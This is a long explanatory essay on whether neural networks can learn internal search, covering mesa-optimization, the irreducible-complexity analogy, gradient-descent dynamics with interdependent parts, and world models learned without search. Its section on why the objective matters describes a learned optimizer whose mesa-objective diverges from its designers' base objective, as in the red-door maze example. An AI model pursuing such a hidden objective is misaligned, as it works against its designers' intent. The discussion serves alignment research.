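# Whether learned search needs a world model, an evaluator and a selection mechanism together

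## The three parts of search and the claim that they only work together

In artificial intelligence, search is a method of choosing an action by generating several candidates, predicting what each would lead to, scoring the predicted results and keeping the action with the best score. The usual example is a chess program that considers thousands of moves before it plays one. Search has three parts. A world model predicts what follows from a state, or from taking an action in a state. An evaluator scores a state, an action or a finished answer by how good it is likely to be. A selection mechanism produces the candidates, compares their scores and chooses one.

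Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, are interested in internal search, which a neural network learns to carry out within its own computation during training, unlike the search that programmers deliberately write into a chess program. One reason to doubt that internal search arises often is that its three parts seem to need each other. A world model's predictions are no use for search unless an evaluator scores them, and the scores are no use unless a selection mechanism compares them. The joint-requirement claim is that the parts are useful for search only when all three are present. If that is true, a training process that improves a network in small steps gains nothing from building one part alone, so it should rarely produce all three. This argument has the same structure as the argument from irreducible complexity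 in disputes about biological evolution.

### Terms from reinforcement learning

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system (the agent) learns from reward. At each time step the agent is in some state s and takes an action a. The environment responds with a new state and a number called the reward. Barto's handbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* defines the agent's policy as a function that gives the probability of each available action in each state. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to maximize the return, which is the sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less.

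Two further functions give the return an agent can expect. The state value V(s) is the expected return when the agent starts from state s. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy after that, according to the slides Sutton and Barto wrote to accompany their reinforcement learning textbook. Value can differ from immediate reward. For example, a chess move that gives up a piece may look bad at first but lead to a strong position. Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2020), an American engineering college, list the elements of a reinforcement learning system as a reward function, a value function, a policy and, "optionally", a model of the environment. So an agent can learn to act well without a world model, as many do.

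In current systems a neural network usually computes the policy or the values. A network is a long chain of arithmetic with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. To train it, engineers choose a loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs get worse. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and shifts all the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

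$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here θ is all the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is the list of slopes and η is the step size. The procedure repeats this step many times. The slopes describe only the immediate neighbourhood of the current weights, which matters for the joint-requirement claim because they give no information about a much better network far away.

### One step of search

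Write M(s,a) for the state that the world model predicts after action a in state s, and C for the set of candidate actions. One step of search is then

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in C} \; V(M(s,a))$$

The selection mechanism supplies a set of candidates, C. The world model M predicts the state each candidate leads to, and the evaluator V assigns each predicted state a number. The selection mechanism then keeps the candidate with the highest number. A fuller version would add any reward collected on the way. A deeper search looks several moves ahead by applying M again to its own predictions, but it has the same three parts.

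Suppose a robot stands at a junction and can go left, straight on or right. It gets a reward of 1 if it eventually reaches its charger and 0 otherwise, so the value of a place is the probability of reaching the charger from there. The three actions lead to places with values of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5. With all three parts working, the robot goes straight on and has a 0.7 chance of reaching the charger. A robot that picks a direction at random has a chance of about 0.47.

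Without the world model, the evaluator can still score the robot's current location, but at the junction it gives a single score that doesn't depend on which way the robot turns next. The robot could drive down each corridor and look, but by then it has acted and may not be able to come back. Without the evaluator, the robot can predict all three places in detail but has no basis for choosing among them. Without the selection mechanism, it can still predict and score, but nothing compares the three actions. It follows its existing policy, and at most it computes that it is heading for a place worth 0.5. If that policy is to turn at random, the robot averages 0.47 when any part is missing and reaches 0.7 only when it has all three.

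The example makes the claim look stronger than it is, for two reasons. First, it removes each part entirely. An evaluator that could only recognize the place worth 0.2 as the worst would already raise the average to 0.6, so the parts must be present but can be crude. Second, the robot had no action values. If it had learned from experience that left, straight on and right are worth 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5 from this junction, it could choose correctly without predicting anything, since Q(s,a) equals V(M(s,a)) in this example. One learned function would replace both the world model and the evaluator. Whether such a robot still searches depends on the definition of search.

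### What counts as search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) provides the definition that most of the alignment literature starts from. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches over possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that do well on an objective the system explicitly represents. A system's behaviour alone does not make it an optimizer. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search because its designer did the searching.

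This definition includes a search space and an explicit objective, which correspond to the selection mechanism and the evaluator, but no world model. Hubinger and colleagues introduce prediction in their example of a network that runs a planning algorithm, which predicts the outcomes of potential plans and looks for those with a desired outcome. Search doesn't need prediction when the objective applies to the candidate itself. For example, they count learning algorithms as optimizers, and a learning algorithm can score a set of weights by running the network on data and measuring the loss. But a plan for crossing a city can be scored beforehand only by predicting what would happen if somebody carried it out. Search therefore requires a world model when it judges candidates by their consequences, as planning in the outside world does.

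Demski (2019) argued in *Selection vs Control* that the word "optimizer" covers two different kinds of process. A selection process can try any option in its space, get feedback on how good it is, and try again; only the final output counts. A control process gets one path. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating when it senses that a room is cold, without comparing possible outcomes. *Control vs selection* illustrates selection with someone who considers a few blueprints for a house before building one. Demski's most relevant example here is a guided missile, which may use a simple world model to track its target yet compute its course from explicit formulas, without search. A chess program combines control and selection. It acts as a controller in the match, where each move counts and cannot be taken back, but it chooses its moves by running a selection process over imagined ones.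 Demski adds that this inner search can do no better than its model allows, while the agent's success depends on what actually happens.

In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) wrote that the standard examples of search generate candidate solutions, evaluate them, and use the evaluations to refine the set of solutions still worth considering. They doubted that learned search would look like this, because people rarely plan by listing complete solutions. A chess player looks for threats and doesn't individually consider the plans that fail to meet them. A traveller planning a long trip knows that it will involve a flight before settling much else. In both cases the mind works on constraints or subproblems, which are not candidate actions in the sense of the set C above, so an observer who looked inside for a list of scored actions might find none.

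*Searching for Searching for Search*, a 2024 follow-up, tries to widen the definition. It lists ten operations that a search may combine, including generating, eliminating, merging and splitting options. Another is comparing options without scoring them, so even the evaluator, understood as a function like V, is not strictly necessary. The post reaches a definition broad enough to cover every case and calls it useless, because it gives no guidance on what to look for in a network. The narrow definition (produce several candidates, score what they would lead to, keep the best) misses some of what people do when they plan, but it is specific enough to check.

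### Why the objective matters

Alignment researchers care about internal search because a search has an objective, which may differ from the one the designers trained for. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. If training produces a network that itself searches, they call the network a mesa-optimizer and whatever its search maximizes the mesa-objective. Training retains the mesa-objective because it led to good performance on the training examples, and no programmer writes it down.

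In their example, an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. The base objective rewards reaching a door, but an agent whose search aims at red things earns the same reward, so training doesn't separate the two aims. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, that agent may travel efficiently to the wrong place. A network without search can also fail in a new situation, but the worry is that a network that searches can find new and effective ways to reach the wrong target. If the evaluator existed before the search did, it may also set the target.

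*Risks from Learned Optimization* supports this mainly with theory. Its authors chose to offer no concrete examples of mesa-optimization, which they expected mostly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They did give a reason why training might favour search. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy, and training has a total of P bits of optimization to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of possibilities. Training can spend everything on ready-made responses, and then each situation gets P/N. Or it can spend f(x) bits on building a network that does x bits of searching by itself in whatever situation it is in. Each situation then gets

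$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

If a system divides P bits equally among N kinds of situation, each gets P/N bits without search. Building a search takes f(x) bits from the total and adds x bits in every kind of situation, so each then gets (P − f(x))/N + x. Search is therefore worthwhile when Nx is greater than f(x). In a hypothetical example, P is 1,000 and a search that adds 30 bits takes 200 bits to build. With five kinds of situation, each gets 190 bits with search and 200 without. With ten, each gets 110 with search and 100 without. Variety favours search because the same search helps in every kind of situation, while a fixed response helps in only one.

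Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The joint-requirement claim casts doubt on one of them, that training picks the best value of x directly. Gradient descent has to reach that value through a long series of intermediate networks.

### Three claims under one name

The claim that a world model, an evaluator and a selection mechanism "only work together" can mean at least three things, and support for one is easily mistaken for support for another.

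The claim that the three parts only work together can be read as a claim about the word "search". If search means scoring the predicted results of several candidates and keeping the best, then a system that lacks any one of prediction, scoring and comparison does not search. This is true, but it implies nothing about what training will produce. It also depends on the definition, because two of the parts are enough under the one in *Risks from Learned Optimization*.

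The claim that the three parts only work together can also mean that each part is useless for any purpose until the others exist. This is a much stronger claim, and one good counterexample per part is enough to refute it. Demski's missile is a possible counterexample for the world model, since tracking a target helps it steer toward the target without any search. The robot with learned action values is a possible counterexample for the evaluator. Both are only illustrations, and Demski was not sure how actual missiles work. How much trained networks and animals benefit from one part without the others is an empirical question.

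Finally, it can mean that training cannot reach a complete search in small steps. This is also an empirical claim, and the doubt about internal search rests on it. Hubinger and colleagues raised the possibility themselves, calling the issue reachability. They wrote that a local method such as gradient descent can produce a mesa-optimizer only if there is a path to it along which performance rises more or less steadily, and that a large portion of the algorithm may have to be in place before performance improves at all. The bluntest statement is in *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, an unfinished 2025 essay on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. The essay says gradient descent has no tendency to build structures whose components each provide no serious benefit until the others are in place.

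Whether the parts are useless alone is a separate question from whether training can reach the combination. Parts that are useful alone might develop in incompatible forms, which training would still struggle to join. Crude versions of the parts, like the evaluator that could recognize only the worst corridor, might also appear together and improve from there, even if each part is useless alone.

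A separate objection to internal search is often raised alongside this one. Vendrov (2022) argued in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* that search uses computation and memory that a network with fixed resources could use for a better direct policy. This objection concerns the resources a finished search uses, so it would hold even if all three parts appeared at once, and it could fail even if the joint-requirement claim were true. Vendrov made an exception for domains with few regularities, such as randomized mazes, where no low-compute shortcut works as well as searching.

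*Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that search is not all-or-nothing. It gives the example of a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who has no time for a proper tree search and relies on heuristics shaped by years of slower searching, perhaps with a step or two of lookahead. The post predicts that networks will show the same mixture, with search-like abilities that grow gradually from one model to the next and are not contained in a clean module. If so, there may be no point at which a finished world model, evaluator and selection mechanism have to be combined. The post also lists results that would count against its prediction, such as a network that solves small packing problems with the textbook algorithm.

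The 2025 essay argues that learned search is unreachable because a search must apply the same evaluation to one candidate after another. A transformer, the network behind current language models, uses each weight only once in a single pass from input to output, so it would need several copies of the evaluator, each learned separately in a different layer. (A model that writes out its reasoning makes a new pass for every word, and one reader asked whether this amounts to a loop.) The essay's author at first accepted a study of transformers that appear to run a form of gradient descent internally as a refutation, but later decided that the case was too special to refute the argument. Another reader replied that if one layer computes a single useful step of optimization and the loss falls, training will strengthen that step whether or not any other layer does the same. This reply assumes that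 one isolated step can lower the loss, which is disputed for a search that has no evaluator yet.

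## How gradient descent builds parts that depend on each other

Biologists have argued about a similar claim since 1996, when the biochemist Michael Behe published *Darwin's Black Box*. Behe called a system irreducibly complex if it has several interacting parts and stops working when it loses any one of them. His examples included blood clotting and the bacterial flagellum, the rotating tail that many bacteria use to swim. He argued that natural selection could not have built such systems in small steps, because every earlier version would have lacked a part and been useless.

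### How biologists answered the argument

Most replies to Behe accept that the finished system needs all its parts, but deny that this rules out a gradual origin. A part may have done something else before it joined the system. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm before any of them flew. Biologists call this change of use exaptation. *Evolution-Bootstrapped Simulation* (Bilokon, 2024) lists exaptation among the standard objections to Behe, along with proposed step-by-step histories for blood clotting, the immune system and the flagellum.

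A part can also start as an improvement and become essential later, as the geneticist Hermann Muller pointed out in 1918. Suppose part A does a job badly by itself and better with part B. Once B is always there, A can change in ways that only work when B is present. The system then fails if either part is removed, even though every step improved it. The same could happen in a network that acts on habit and gains a crude ability to predict. Training could weaken the habits that prediction makes unnecessary, and the network would then fail without its predictions.

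Some routes may also lead through worse versions. Biologists picture fitness, an organism's expected reproductive success, as height on a landscape, where a harmful intermediate is a valley between two peaks. *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026) quotes John Maynard Smith, who held that functional proteins must form a network in which single mutations lead from one to the next without passing through nonfunctional ones. He also asked how often evolution had broken this rule. Sewall Wright thought chance could carry populations across valleys. In his theory, which Grimmer (2026) reviews in *Direct From Darwin*, small isolated groups drift at random through poor combinations of genes until some come within reach of a higher peak. His rival Ronald Fisher gave chance a much smaller role and expected a large population to climb whatever slope it was on.

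### An experiment with digital organisms

In 2003 Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested these ideas in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*. Their organisms were computer programs that copied themselves with occasional random errors and competed for processing time. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could do nothing useful except copy itself. A program earned extra processing time if it computed any of nine logic functions on strings of bits. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings and outputs whether the bits at each position match. A program needs at least five logic operations to compute EQU. Doing so multiplied its processing speed by 32, while computing one of the simplest functions doubled it.

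When all nine functions earned rewards, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. The researchers then withdrew the reward for one or two of the simpler functions at a time, in every combination, and EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations. When only EQU earned a reward, it evolved in 0 of 50. Those 50 populations had produced more variants on average than the populations rewarded for all nine functions (about 21.5 million against 12.2 million), so having too few variants doesn't explain the failure.

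Lenski and colleagues studied one successful population in detail. The first program in it to compute EQU had 60 instructions, and replacing any one of 35 of them with a blank destroyed the function. EQU was irreducibly complex by Behe's criterion, yet it had appeared after 111 recorded steps from an ancestor that could compute nothing. Of the 35 instructions, 22 also served simpler functions, an example of exaptation. No particular simpler function was necessary, since each was missing from at least one of the programs that gave rise to EQU.

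The mutation one step before EQU appeared disabled a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. In 3 of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier. Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution*, explained why this happened so often. A mutation that lowers fitness by a fraction s survives for about 1/s generations, and a second mutation must make up for the loss within that time. The digital organisms had a mutation rate of 0.0025 per instruction, high enough to make such pairs fairly common. Barton and Zuidema thought such pairs were unlikely in most real organisms.

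This experiment refutes Behe's inference but partly supports the joint-requirement claim. A function that depends on dozens of parts evolved only when simpler functions were rewarded along the way. Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that rewarding simpler functions unfairly favored this result, and replied that evolutionary theory requires such rewards.

### A loss with three factors

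For gradient descent, a few lines of algebra show what happens when parts have no separate value. Let a, b and c stand for how well developed a network's world model, evaluator and selection mechanism are, with 0 for an absent part and 1 for a complete one. Suppose that performance depends only on their product:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$$

If any part is 0 then the loss is 1/2, however good the other two are. This is the joint-requirement claim in its strictest form. Gradient descent pushes a in the direction that lowers the loss, with a strength of

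$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = (1 - abc)\,bc$$

The expressions for b and c have the same form, so the push on each part is proportional to the product of the other two. If b and c are both 1 and a is 0, the push on a is 1, and training builds the missing part immediately. If b and c are both exactly 0, all three slopes are 0 and training makes no progress, even when a is complete.

Engineers set a network's initial weights to small random numbers, so the weights rarely start at exactly zero. Their growth is easiest to calculate under gradient flow, the limit in which the steps of gradient descent become so small that the weights move continuously. When all three parts start at the same small value x, each grows at the rate x²(1 − x³). If one part stays at 1, the two small parts each grow at the rate x(1 − x²), and if two stay at 1, the one small part grows at the rate 1 − x. The table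 gives the time that the small parts take to reach 0.5 in each case.

| Parts that start small | Time from 0.01 to 0.5 | Time from 0.001 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 98 | 998 |
| Two | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| One | 0.68 | 0.69 |

If b and c start at 1 and are free to change, they rise slightly and the last time falls from 0.68 to 0.67. So three parts that are useless alone can still develop together, but slowly, and the delay grows tenfold if they start ten times smaller. The first part that training builds for some other reason saves the most time. A network that already has a good world model but no evaluator or selection mechanism needs about 4 time units, compared with 98 for a network with none of the three.

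The same loss arises in a real, though very simple, kind of network. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, analysed deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. Such a network can compute nothing that a single layer couldn't, but its training is more complicated because the layers multiply one another. From suitable starting weights, the strength u with which the network has learned a given pattern is a product of one number per layer. If the pattern has strength s in the data and all m layers contribute equally, then u grows (up to a choice of time unit) as

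$$\frac{du}{dt} = m\,u^{\,2-2/m}\,(s-u)$$

With three layers and s = 1, this describes the three-factor loss exactly. With two or more layers, growth is slow while u is small and then speeds up sharply, which produces long plateaus followed by sudden improvement. In simulations, a network with a nonlinear step followed similar curves on the same task, although Saxe and colleagues thought the similarity would depend on the problem.

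They also found something close to exaptation, the reuse of a part built for another purpose. They first trained a five-layer linear network to reproduce images of handwritten digits, which brought the strengths of its layers near to 1. They then trained it to classify the digits. It learned faster than a network that started from small random weights, even counting the time spent on the first task. According to their theory, the first task only helps if the patterns along which the inputs vary match the patterns that the second task uses.

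Rawal and DeWeese (2026) extended the timing results to nonlinear networks in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*. They assume that the first r layers start at a small scale ε and the rest at normal size. The time to leave the initial plateau doesn't depend on ε when r is 1, grows as log(1/ε) when r is 2, and grows as 1/ε^(r−2) when r is 3 or more. The three rows of the table follow the same pattern. Adding layers that start at normal size changes the time only by a constant factor. The result requires the target to have some linear correlation with the inputs, because that correlation provides the initial slope that starts the growth.

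It's uncertain how far this applies to large networks. In the theory, a network passes near a series of saddle points (where the slope is zero although the loss could still fall) and becomes more complex after each. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) says that establishing this pattern for the whole of training is an open problem, especially in deeper networks. According to *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), the existing results for transformers assume a restricted form of attention and starting weights close to zero. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) says this picture applies best to early learning and simple settings, because noise and high-dimensional effects complicate it elsewhere.

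### Staircases and parities

The three-factor loss represents each part as a single number that training only has to increase. In practice, training must also find which of many features belong together. Theorists study this problem using functions whose inputs x₁, x₂ and so on are each +1 or −1.

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, trained the same five-layer network on two targets, each with 30 inputs. One target was the product of ten inputs. A network that has found nine of the ten gains nothing, because the product of those nine has no correlation with the product of all ten. The other target was a sum that leads up to the same product:

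$$x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \dots + x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}$$

The network made no progress on the single product but learned the whole sum almost perfectly, including its last term. It learned the terms from shortest to longest. Once it had x₁x₂, it needed to find only one more input to get x₁x₂x₃, and the loss fell when it did. Abbe and colleagues call such a target a staircase. They proved that a class of networks, trained one layer at a time, can efficiently learn functions in which every term with two or more inputs contains another term of the function with one input fewer.

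The contrast resembles the one between 23 of 50 populations and 0 of 50. Recent theory shows that the steps needn't be so small. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (Ren, Wang and Lee, 2026) allows each new term to combine several earlier ones. Pairs of inputs can join into groups of four, and those into groups of eight, so the terms double in length with each layer. The paper proves that sufficiently deep networks learn such functions efficiently, whereas networks of fixed depth cannot even approximate some of them. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and Lee, 2026) gives a more general condition for training one layer at a time, which is a precise version of the requirement that intermediate stages be useful. Such training works if the labels provide a clean signal to the intermediate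 layers and the relevant features are at least weakly identifiable.

Gradient descent takes longer to learn a function when an intermediate step is missing, because it must make a larger jump. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) introduced the term leap complexity for the size of the largest jump, and *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) describes this jump as determining how long learning takes to move from one saddle point to the next.

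Training can succeed without a staircase if the number of interdependent inputs is small. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on sparse parities, where the correct answer is the product of k of the n inputs and the network must find which k. They tried n = 10, 20 and 30 with k = 2, 3 and 4. Every type of network they tested solved every combination with at least one learning rate, usually in a fifth or more of the trials, although a few types needed larger batches. For most types, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

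Barak and colleagues showed that in many cases the gradients at the start of training already differ slightly between the relevant inputs and the others. Training amplifies this difference, so the weights improve steadily while the loss hardly changes. If the network were searching at random until it found the answer, some runs should succeed early, but the researchers saw none do so in a million trials.

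They also analysed a simplified network that multiplies k factors. The slope for the relevant weight in each factor is the product of the relevant weights in the others, just as the slope for a is proportional to bc. With three or more factors and many inputs to choose from, the network spends nearly all its training time at an error of 49% or worse. The loss in the earlier example with a, b and c also stays nearly flat for most of training. After 90 of the 98 time units, each part has grown tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, but the loss has fallen only from 0.500 to 0.499, so someone watching only the loss would see almost no sign of this growth.

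A sudden improvement in performance is weak evidence that a part appeared suddenly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes controlled experiments on attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. Many heads gradually developed the ability to continue a repeated pattern, and their combined effect produced the sharp change in performance.

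However, the number of training steps needed to learn a sparse parity grows roughly as n to the power k, where n is the number of inputs and k is the number that determine the parity. With 30 inputs, there are 4,060 ways to choose three and about 30 million ways to choose ten, which fits with the failure of Abbe's network on the single product. Training can find a few interdependent features even if none of them is useful alone, but ten among thirty are already too many.

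### Whether changing every weight at once removes the need for useful intermediates

Some people who debate internal search think that gradient descent can build structures that evolution cannot. Evolution mostly tests one mutation at a time, so each mutation has to be useful on its own or spread by luck. Gradient descent changes every weight in each step, so they think it could build several stages of an algorithm before any of them is useful. Others reply that gradient descent is stricter than evolution, because it moves each weight only in the direction that lowers the loss.

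The reply is correct about small steps. If δᵢ is the change in weight θᵢ, then

$$L(\theta + \delta) \approx L(\theta) + \sum_i \delta_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}$$

The benefit of a small joint change is approximately the sum of the benefits of the separate changes, so gradient descent gives no extra weight to combinations. In the three-factor loss with a = 1 and b = c = 0, raising b and c together by 0.1 would lower the loss from 0.500 to 0.490, while raising either alone would achieve nothing. Gradient descent never makes the joint change because both slopes are zero. Evolution has the advantage in this case because it could make the change through a lucky double mutation.

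Changing everything at once does help when parts have to stay matched. Suppose that a network holds two copies of a number, p and q, whose average should rise from 0 to 1, and that any difference between them is costly:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \tfrac{p+q}{2}\right)^2 + 50\,(p-q)^2$$

A mutation that raises p alone by 0.1 increases the loss from 0.50 to 0.95. Whenever p and q are equal, the loss has the same slope for both, so gradient descent raises them together and never incurs the penalty for a difference. This matters for search because an evaluator must be able to read the states that the world model predicts. If a better way of representing those states requires changes to both parts, gradient descent can make them in the same step.

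Barak and colleagues found that a deep network learned a parity almost perfectly when they trained all its layers together, but did no better than chance when they trained one layer at a time, freezing each before training the next.

Gradient descent can also respond to smaller advantages than evolution can. In a population of N organisms, chance tends to outweigh fitness differences much smaller than 1/N. An exact gradient has no such limit, but in practice engineers estimate it from a batch of examples, which adds noise. Barak and colleagues' proof for a standard two-layer network required very large batches, but a single example per step was enough in many of their experiments.

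In other respects the two processes are more alike than the debate suggests. Grimmer proved that gradient descent with a particular kind of added noise faithfully simulates an asexual population whose traits vary continuously. This result doesn't directly cover Lenski's experiment, because the instructions in his programs don't vary continuously. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) classes stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent, which uses random batches, as a kind of cumulative selection. Its variation isn't random, but the same is true of the variation that breeders control in domesticated animals.

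Gradient descent changes all the weights at once, which weakens the requirement that intermediate stages be useful but doesn't remove it. Each part still needs a gradient that leads toward it. That gradient can be far too small to show in the loss, as long as it points the right way for long enough.

### What the three-factor model leaves out

In the model, gradient descent builds three parts that are each useless alone. This refutes the claim that it can never do so, but the model omits several things that would make search harder to learn.

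One is competition from simpler solutions. Suppose that the network can also produce part of the right output through a direct response r, such as a memorized move, so that the loss becomes

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - r - abc)^2$$

If r starts at 0 and the three parts at 0.01, then r approaches 1 within a few time units. The error and the slope for every part disappear, so the parts stop growing at about 0.0101 and search never develops. If two of the parts start at 1, the missing one grows to about 0.47 before the error disappears, and search supplies more than half of the output. Whether search develops, and how quickly, can therefore depend on which parts already exist. Vendrov's exception for randomized mazes has a counterpart here, because r could not grow far enough in such a domain to remove the error.

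Engineers also often add a small penalty on large weights, known as weight decay. With a penalty of λ(a² + b² + c²)/2, each part shrinks at a rate of λ times its size unless the slope of the original loss outweighs this. When all three parts are at 0.01, each gets an upward push of only 0.0001, so any λ above 0.01 shrinks them toward zero and turns the long plateau for three missing parts into a valley. A λ of 0.02 would hardly slow the growth of one or two missing parts.

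The most serious omission is that a real evaluator or world model consists of many weights rather than one number, and many of those weights may have to be right before the part works at all. If search improves performance only after dozens of features are in place together, it is more like the single product of ten inputs than like abc, and the estimate of 98 time units is far too low. Abbe and colleagues conjectured that ordinary networks cannot learn staircases whose lower steps are missing, even when the upper steps are present. Training has those lower steps if crude predictions or rough value estimates already reduce the loss. Whether they do depends on how much a world model and an evaluator help a network that doesn't yet compare candidates.

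## What a world model does without search

Some world models are never used for search. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) gives forecasting simulators and video models as examples, which predict how a system or scene will develop, but no planner uses their predictions to choose actions. Training could build a world model inside a network before any search existed if the model's predictions lowered the loss without search. This can happen when prediction is itself the task, when learning to predict improves the features a policy uses, when predictions replace missing observations, or when they provide imagined experience for a policy to learn from.

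### Prediction as the training task

A language model trains by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), and a video model by predicting the next frame. The loss measures prediction error directly, so any improvement in the world model lowers the loss. By contrast, a better world model did not lower the three-factor loss without an evaluator and a selection mechanism.

A network might predict a sequence from surface patterns, without representing the world. Researchers have examined this with Othello, in which two players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip any opposing discs they enclose. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes training a transformer on lists of moves from games, such as "A4", without telling it the rules or the layout of the board. According to *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), the synthetic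 games consisted of randomly chosen legal moves. Learning which moves were good therefore wouldn't have helped the network predict the next one. But a move is legal only if it flips at least one disc, so tracking the board makes legal moves much easier to predict, and there are far too many possible games to memorize.

To look for the board inside the network, researchers train a probe, a small separate model that predicts the state of each square from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the internal representation and check whether the network's choices change as if the world itself had changed, a method described in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025). The 2023 paper found that the representation is linear, so a weighted sum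 of activations is enough to read it.

Richens and colleagues raise two qualifications. The first is that researchers train a probe on correctly labelled boards, so it can be unclear whether the world model is in the network, in the probe or partly in both. A linear probe reduces this worry because it can compute so little by itself. The second, which matters more for search, is that representing the current board is different from predicting what a move would do to it. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) uses the looser meaning of a world model, a mapping of the world that ideally preserves its structure. The Othello network as a whole does more than represent the current board. If someone adds a move to the transcript, the network predicts which replies would then be legal, and those depend on the discs that the move flips.

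### Prediction as an extra loss

Engineers can also add prediction to a network whose main task is to act. The network gets a second output, which predicts the next observation, and training minimizes

$$L = L_{\text{policy}} + \lambda L_{\text{prediction}}$$

where λ sets how much the prediction counts. Both outputs draw on the same internal features, so the prediction loss changes the features that the policy uses. This helps most when rewards are rare. If a robot takes 100 steps and gets a single reward at the end, the reward gives it one number to learn from, while prediction gives it 100 observations.

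*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) applies a similar idea to language-model agents, using either a separate simulator of the environment or one model that both acts and predicts. It argues that predicting the next state accurately uses reasoning, knowledge, instruction following and the handling of long inputs, all of which an agent also needs. The benefit must depend on how much the two tasks overlap, as it did when Saxe and colleagues trained a network to reproduce digits before classifying them. For example, learning to predict how clouds move behind a chess board will not make a network better at chess.

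This use of prediction may not leave a usable world model. An engineer can delete the prediction output after training, and the policy then keeps its better features but no longer predicts anything.

### Filling in what the agent cannot see

An agent that sees only part of its environment, or sees it only now and then, can use predictions in place of the missing observations. In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) tested whether needing to fill these gaps is enough to make an agent learn a world model when nothing rewards accurate prediction.

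In observational dropout, the agent receives an observation from its real environment at each time step only with probability p, the peek probability. Otherwise, a second network, the model, generates an observation from the previous one (real or generated) and the agent's last action. The policy's input does not indicate whether an observation is real or generated. Training adjusts both networks to increase reward in the real environment and never compares the model's outputs with what actually happened. Neither network scores states or compares candidate actions.

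In one task, a cart had to swing a hinged pole upright and balance it. Agents that saw only 10% of the frames still solved the task, and those that saw 5% solved it half of the time. To find out what the models had learned, Freeman and colleagues trained new policies from scratch inside them, then tested those policies on the real task. Many of the policies could swing the real pole up and balance it briefly, especially those trained in models whose original agents had rarely seen real frames. Agents that could look often didn't need the model, and it never learned useful dynamics.

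With 120 units, these models even produced better policies than a model of the same size trained explicitly to predict the next observation. The advantage disappeared when the researchers made the explicit predictor ten times wider.

All the models were wrong in some way. In one, the pole came to rest at a slight angle, so a policy trained there could balance the real pole only for a while. In a grid world with apples to collect and fires to avoid, a typical model made reliable predictions only for moving down and right. In a car-racing game, a model that had gone many steps without a real frame predicted a turn that wasn't there. The errors did little harm because the policy either didn't depend on those predictions or soon got a real observation that corrected them.

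Freeman and colleagues also used the racing game to test how useful a model's features were for driving. They froze the model's weights and trained a linear policy whose only input was the activity of the model's hidden layer. Some of these policies averaged about 800 points, enough to get around the track with an occasional mistake. Average scores were highest with models trained at a peek probability of around 40%. Training had to make the model necessary, but an agent that almost never saw the road could not learn to drive well.

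These experiments show that a world model can be useful before an evaluator and a selection mechanism exist. They are weaker evidence that ordinary training would produce a world model that search could use, because the researchers built a separate network for it, with outputs in the same format as real observations. Even with this design, one type of network in the grid world learned outputs that nobody could interpret as predictions, although policies trained with it did almost as well as the others.

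### Learning from imagined experience

In the early 1990s, Richard Sutton proposed an agent called Dyna, which learns from imagined steps as well as real ones. Suppose it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It first adjusts its estimate of the action value:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here α is the step size and γ sets how much later rewards count. The agent also uses the same step of experience to improve its world model. It then picks states and actions it has met before, gets the next state and reward from the model, and applies the same update to these imagined steps. When it acts, it takes the action with the highest value without predicting anything.

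Suppose a robot is ten actions from its charger, all its values start at 0, and α and γ are both 1. After the first trip, only the last action has a value of 1. Each further trip carries that value back by one action, so the first action doesn't get its value until the tenth trip. With a world model, the robot can carry the value back to the first action in nine imagined steps after the first trip, if it takes them in order from the charger backwards.

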